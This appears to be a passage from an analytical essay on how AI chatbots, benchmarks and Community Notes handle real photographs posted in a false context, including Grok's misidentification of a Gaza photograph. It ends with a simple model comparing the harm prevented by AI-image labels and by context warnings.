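Sniffer did far worse on posts that people had actually shared. For *XNote*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,088 English-language posts from X that put a real photograph in a false context, each with its Community Note. They added 1,088 ordinary news photographs, each with the text of its article. Sniffer caught only 30% of the false-context posts, and its overall accuracy was 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Ma and colleagues think Sniffer's synthetic training examples were probably too simple.

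GPT-5 did best, judging 84% of the items correctly without web search but only 80% with it. Searching also lowered the accuracy of five of the other six systems, apparently because many of the retrieved pages were irrelevant.

The 84% is suspiciously high for a system that was given only the post. GPT-5 may have memorised some of the photographs during training. It may also have sorted the items by type of text, since the misleading items were social media posts and the honest ones were news articles. About a fifth of the misleading items concerned conspiracy theories, compared with 0.1% of the honest ones. A harder test would also include honest posts from X.

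Ma and colleagues also asked each system to draft a Community Note for the misleading posts and measured how closely the wording matched the human note. The best score on one common measure, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.15. Two correct notes can have few words in common, so a low score doesn't mean a draft was wrong.

A post with 1.3 million views showed Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, beside a woman described as the First Lady. She was a poet visiting with a delegation of writers. Without search results, the open model Qwen3-VL wrongly answered that neither person was a recognised Syrian official. With search results, it correctly identified the woman as a poet but gave no link. GPT-5 with web search got the facts right and cited a fact check. Search can therefore be essential for a note, which has to tell readers what the picture shows, even if it makes yes-or-no verdicts less accurate.

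XNote also helps show how many false captions a camera's record could contradict, which the earlier counts left open. The date was misleading in 57% of the posts and the place in 41%. Software seems to be worse at checking the date. Peterka and Bohacek (2025), in *Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata*, tested six language models and found them promising at judging whether a photograph's place of origin suited a news article, but weaker on its date. A signed capture date would therefore help these tools if it reached them.

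### Judging a picture without a caption

*EVISCENE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that receives a picture without a caption and a general instruction to verify it, so it has to work out for itself which questions to investigate. It must decide whether the facts support the situation shown, regardless of whether a camera or an AI model made the picture. It can take up to 24 actions, such as reading a sign, running a reverse image search or opening a web page, and it chooses each one based on what it has found so far. The researchers blocked fact-checking sites so that it couldn't look up the answer.

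They tested it on 1,527 pictures: 377 were factually supported and 1,150 were not. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the success rates on those two groups.

| System | Balanced accuracy | Correct verdict with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, picture only | 75.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5, with investigation | 78.1% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, picture only | 65.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task, with investigation | 79.1% | 52.3% |

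Investigation made GPT-5.5's verdicts hardly more accurate but much more useful, because a fact checker can't publish "probably false" without a reason. Even so, about a third of the trained system's correct verdicts lacked sufficient evidence. Removing web search lowered the figure in the last column the most, from 52.3% to 35.9%. Removing image retrieval lowered it to 40.0%. The scores may be slightly too high, because the Google model that graded the answers had also helped with the training.

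A test without captions can't cover cases like the Hezbollah photograph, where only the post was misleading. The method suits pictures with the claim written on them, which Dufour and colleagues found to be the usual form of context manipulation in fact checks.

Checking context can also expose AI-generated pictures. Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *MIC*, used AI to change one detail in real news photographs, such as a flag or a road sign, so that it no longer fitted the caption. The system they trained scored 95 out of 100 at telling consistent from inconsistent pairs, while Sniffer scored 47 and GPT-5.4-mini 54. Their system had an advantage because it had trained on edits of the same kind. All of the inconsistent pictures and none of the consistent ones were AI-edited, so the system could have got some answers right by detecting traces of AI. But it also named the right kind of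 inconsistency about 90% of the time, which suggests that it relied on more than those traces.

### Grok and the photograph from Gaza

Most people who want software to check a picture use a chatbot rather than a research system. On 26 July 2025 Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press photographed a girl begging for food in Gaza City. An X account with nearly 2 million followers posted the picture, and a user asked the chatbot Grok to verify it. Grok replied that it showed a Yazidi girl fleeing Islamic State near Sinjar mountain in Iraq on 10 August 2014.

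DW ran a reverse image search and found the AP original, with a record of the time and place. Another AP photograph showed the same girl from a different angle. By then, many X users had repeated Grok's answer and dismissed the picture as misinformation. People were using Grok to detect false context, but it had falsely identified this picture as a case of it, giving an exact date that made the answer sound well researched.

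Similar mistakes followed. Al-Monitor (2025) reports that Grok misidentified a photograph of a nine-year-old girl in Gaza as one taken in Yemen seven years earlier. Users then accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted it, of spreading disinformation. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes Grok attributing pictures of freshly dug graves in Minab, Iran, to Jakarta, and giving other users a different explanation.

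Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) helps explain such errors. It describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten photographs from news agencies and asked for the place, date and photographer. Only 14 of 280 answers were fully correct. The chatbots usually described the picture in words and searched for those words, whereas a reverse image search matches the picture itself. Many photographs fit the same description. One chatbot mistook a kitchen in Morocco with a partly collapsed ceiling for a similar kitchen in Ukraine. Grok misidentified a flood in Valencia as one in Venice because someone in the picture was wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt.

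Newer models do better on many tasks, but Full Fact found 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial that began in February 2026. The charity put questions to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing its own fact checks. ChatGPT and all three Gemini models said that a video of a September 2025 march showed a different march in May 2026. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate.

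OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer channels rather than their ordinary apps, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google also said that when it repeated the test on its website, the site "consistently debunked" the same claims. By then, Full Fact had published its fact checks, and several chatbots had already corrected their answers by citing them. The more important test is how a chatbot answers before anyone has published a fact check.

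Chatbots can still help when a photograph has no earlier copy. In a test republished by GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, Bellingcat asked 24 AI models where its own holiday photographs were taken, and Google's AI Mode did best. A guess based on the landscape or road signs gives fact checkers somewhere to look, as long as they don't mistake it for a match.

### AI-written Community Notes

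X now uses versions of Grok to draft Community Notes, and these drafts go through much stricter checks than Grok's chatbot answers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the team that runs the system, says that if a draft claims a picture is out of context, the source it cites must contain "an exact match" for the picture. Grok's claim about Iraq should have failed that test, since no page from 2014 could have contained a photograph from 2025. Human raters then decide whether X shows the note.

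In June 2026 this system wrote 52% of the notes that raters found helpful, although it used only 22% of all ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had proposed notes only from AI writers and another 30% had them only from human writers. The daily number of helpful notes was 86% higher in September 2026 than just before X admitted AI writers a year earlier. These figures cover notes on every subject, and the team is assessing its own product.

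An outside trial, reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), had more modest results. Raters judged 13% of the AI-written notes helpful, compared with 18% of human ones. The AI notes took a median of 7.4 hours to reach that status, and the human notes took 5.9. But raters rejected only 1% of the AI notes, compared with 4% of the human ones. The AI writer started later and so collected fewer ratings, which explains at least part of the gap.

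### Whether a chatbot improves people's own judgement

Even a reliable tool can check only the pictures people bring to it, so it would be useful if using one also taught them to check pictures themselves. Jaidka and colleagues tested whether this happens in the experiment that included the photograph of Zelensky in Singapore. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore saw real photographs with false captions. Some received no help, some links to sources, and some a written explanation. The rest talked to a chatbot that followed a check modelled on Sniffer's method, asking them about the picture, the source and the evidence before it gave a verdict.

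Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was slightly better than the group without help at telling true claims from false ones. The difference was 0.097 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The links and the written explanation had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. All three kinds of help made people less willing to share false claims by a similar amount, about 0.12 standard deviations.

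A week later, none of the groups had kept an advantage. The chatbot group had declined the most, though the pooled result was just short of statistical significance. In India, it declined about as much on new claims as on claims participants had seen before. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that people had learned to trust the chatbot's verdict rather than to do the check. They recommend showing users the original caption and the search result so that users can make the comparison themselves.

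This is a reason to put context beside the picture every time rather than rely on one lesson lasting. It would also take less work than a conversation with every viewer.

### A simple model of harm prevented

Whether more effort should go into AI marks or into context depends on how much harm each can prevent. For either kind of image, the calculation is:

harm prevented = number of images × harm per image × share reached in time × effect of the warning

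This example uses 100 viral images. Based on the estimate from Chrysidis and colleagues' data, 24 are AI-generated and 53 are false-context photographs. The other 23, which the example leaves out, are edited. Every other input below is an assumption, including that each image does one unit of harm if nobody intervenes.

- **AI-generated images:** 60% carry a readable mark, platforms label half of those, and a label reduces the harm by 20%. The result is 24 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 1.4 images' worth of harm prevented.
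- **False-context photographs:** 40% have an original that someone can trace, 30% of those get a warning in time, and the warning also reduces the harm by 20%. The result is 53 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 1.3.

AI labels prevent slightly more harm than context warnings, even though false-context photographs are more than twice as common, because the labels reach 30% of their targets and the warnings reach only 12%. Both methods leave most of the harm in place. Their order is also easily reversed, and the next table shows where this happens when one input is changed at a time.

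| Input | Assumed value | Context prevents more harm if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images with a readable mark | 60% | below 53% |
| Marked images that platforms label | 50% | below 44% |
| Reduction in harm from an AI label | 20% | below 18% |
| False-context photographs that someone can trace | 40% | above 45% |
| Traceable photographs with a warning in time | 30% | above 34% |
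| Reduction in harm from a context warning | 20% | above 23% |
| Harm from a false-context photograph, relative to an AI-generated image | 1 | above 1.13 |

The result also depends on which images are counted. With the shares for all posts in the Community Notes data instead of the viral ones, context prevents about 1.4 units and AI marks about 1.0. AI marks would also lose the lead they have with the shares for viral posts if AI labels made unlabelled photographs more believable, and so increased the harm from each false-context photograph by just 0.3%.

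### Replacing the assumptions with measurements

The assumed labelling rate of 30% is too high for the platforms that Science Feedback studied in Europe, where only 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation had a visible label. At that rate, the harm prevented by AI marks falls from 1.4 to about 0.8. The labelling rate may have risen since the study.

The assumption that people can trace 40% of false-context photographs may be too low. A reverse image search found matching pages for 971 of the 1,088 misleading posts in XNote, or 89%. That figure is an upper limit because every post in the collection already had a Community Note, so somebody had probably worked out what the picture showed. Some of the pages may also have been fact checks that didn't exist when the post was spreading, and a matching page can repeat the false caption.

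Community Notes provide a more direct measure of how many people a warning could reach. Multiplying the rates of agreement and helpfulness for posts with false-context images suggests that about 19% of them eventually showed a helpful note, which is better than the assumed 12%. But many of these notes may have come too late, because the median wait for the first note was 9.4 hours and raters then had to agree on it.

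If those notes had appeared immediately and reduced harm by 20%, they would have prevented about 2.0 units of harm. They would match the 0.8 units from AI labels if 39% of the harm was still to come when the notes appeared. That seems plausible for a rumour that spreads for days, but not for a false report of an attack that people act on within an hour.

The two kinds of warning probably differ in effect too. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated the effect of attaching a note, which Miller and colleagues report as 46% fewer reposts. Labels that mentioned only AI barely changed people's intention to engage. If a context note reduced the remaining harm by 46% and an AI label by 20%, notes would match labels even if they appeared when only 17% of the harm was still to come. However, fewer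 reposts don't necessarily mean proportionally less harm. An earlier study cited by Chrysidis and colleagues also found no significant overall drop in engagement after X introduced notes to everyone, probably because the notes came too late.

These measurements favour context more than the original assumptions did, but they come from different platforms and years. Nobody has measured how much harm is still to come when a note appears, or how the average harm from a false-context photograph compares with that from an AI-generated image. Platforms could study the timing fairly easily, because they know when each person saw a post.

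Notes are also used for AI-generated images. By the same calculation, about 21% of posts with such images eventually showed a helpful note. Faster notes would therefore help with both AI-generated images and real photographs in false context, while better AI marks would help only with AI-generated images.

### What the next improvement would cost

A method that has prevented more harm so far isn't necessarily the best place for the next pound. Starting from the original assumptions, raising one input by ten percentage points would prevent this much more harm:

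| Improvement | Additional harm prevented |
|---|---|
| AI-generated images with a mark, from 60% to 70% | 0.24 |
| Marked images with a label, from 50% to 60% | 0.29 |
| Traceable photographs, from 40% to 50% | 0.32 |
| Traceable photographs with a timely warning, from 30% to 40% | 0.42 |

Faster warnings about false context have the largest benefit, even though AI marks were ahead in total. Cost can change the order again. If improving labels cost £1 million and speeding up warnings cost £2 million, better labels would prevent 0.29 units per million pounds and faster warnings would prevent 0.21.

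Labelling may well be easier to improve for now, because updating platforms' software to read the marks it missed in Indicator's audits is mostly a one-off job. Once platforms have done this, further work on labelling will bring less benefit, because the AI images still unlabelled will come from generators that add no marks.

AI-image detectors are a poor substitute for those missing marks. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detectors on images from their collection and found that all six became worse at recognising AI-generated images as generators improved. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% in early 2023 and 39% in late 2025. The real photographs in the test were all false-context images, and the six detectors wrongly labelled 15% to 31% of them as AI-generated. Such a label might lead a viewer to rightly distrust the photograph, but it would not show where the photograph came from.

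Tracing images also has diminishing returns. Widely published agency photographs are easy to find, but a frame from a stranger's phone video may take hours to trace or have no earlier copy online.

Writing notes has become cheap. Each GPT-5 call in Ma and colleagues' tests cost about three cents. The largest feed of candidate posts for X's AI writers contained 682,889 posts over 28 days in June 2026, so making one call per post would cost about $20,500. A system that searches, drafts several versions and checks its sources would cost more, but probably still not much for a large platform.

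Volunteer raters' attention is much scarcer. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X can show it, and 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer. More drafts could even slow the system down if raters had to read poor ones. X's software therefore discards weak drafts and deletes notes that get poor early ratings.

Raters can't judge a note until somebody has written one, so the software also has to find misleading posts early. In the feed that requires several users to request a note, half of the posts were more than ten hours old when they arrived. In the largest feed, which accepts weaker signals, the median age was about three hours, and a tenth of the posts arrived within nine minutes of being published. Wider monitoring could save several hours, provided the software is good at ignoring posts that aren't misleading.

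### Who can pay for which improvement

No single budget covers both marking and context, so money can't move freely from one to the other as it does in the model. An AI laboratory that stopped marking its pictures would save very little, and it wouldn't gain a news archive or the right to add notes on another company's platform. The EU and California also require marking, so companies covered by those laws can't spend that money on something else.

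| Who | What they control | Where more effort could help |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Marks on their own images, and the chatbots people use for checking | Chatbots that search for the picture itself and link to a matching copy |
| Search engines | An index of earlier copies | Showing the date of the earliest known copy |
| Platforms | Labels, notes and what appears beside a post | Reading existing marks, and finding misleading posts sooner |
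| News agencies | Dated originals with captions | Making archives easier to search and verify |
| Fact checkers | Staff who can trace difficult cases | More investigations, published sooner |

Some of the money for restoring context was lost in 2025, when Meta stopped paying outside organisations to check posts in the United States and introduced its own version of Community Notes. Miller and colleagues report that TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems. According to DW's review of 2025, users turned to chatbots such as Grok after Meta's decision. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes people relying on Grok for checks during that June's fighting, just as platforms were cutting back their own moderation.

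Volunteers and software can replace some of fact checkers' work, but they also depend on it. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that notes on well-documented falsehoods are especially likely to cite fact checkers, and Full Fact's articles allowed several chatbots to correct their answers. If platforms pay for fewer investigations, automated tools will have fewer findings to draw on.

The dependence on fact checkers is weaker in the first few hours. Ma and colleagues found that notes on false-context images cited social media far more often than fact-checking sites, probably because the fact checks didn't exist yet. So professional fact checkers may contribute most by working on cases that take longer to solve and by giving later notes and chatbots something reliable to cite.

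A few companies could do more about both problems on their own. Google makes image generators, reads their watermarks and runs one of the largest image search engines. When someone asks Gemini whether a picture is AI-generated, Google could also show the earliest copy in its index, with the date and original caption. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and runs Community Notes, already requires an exact match before its note writer can call a picture out of context. It could apply the same rule to Grok's replies.
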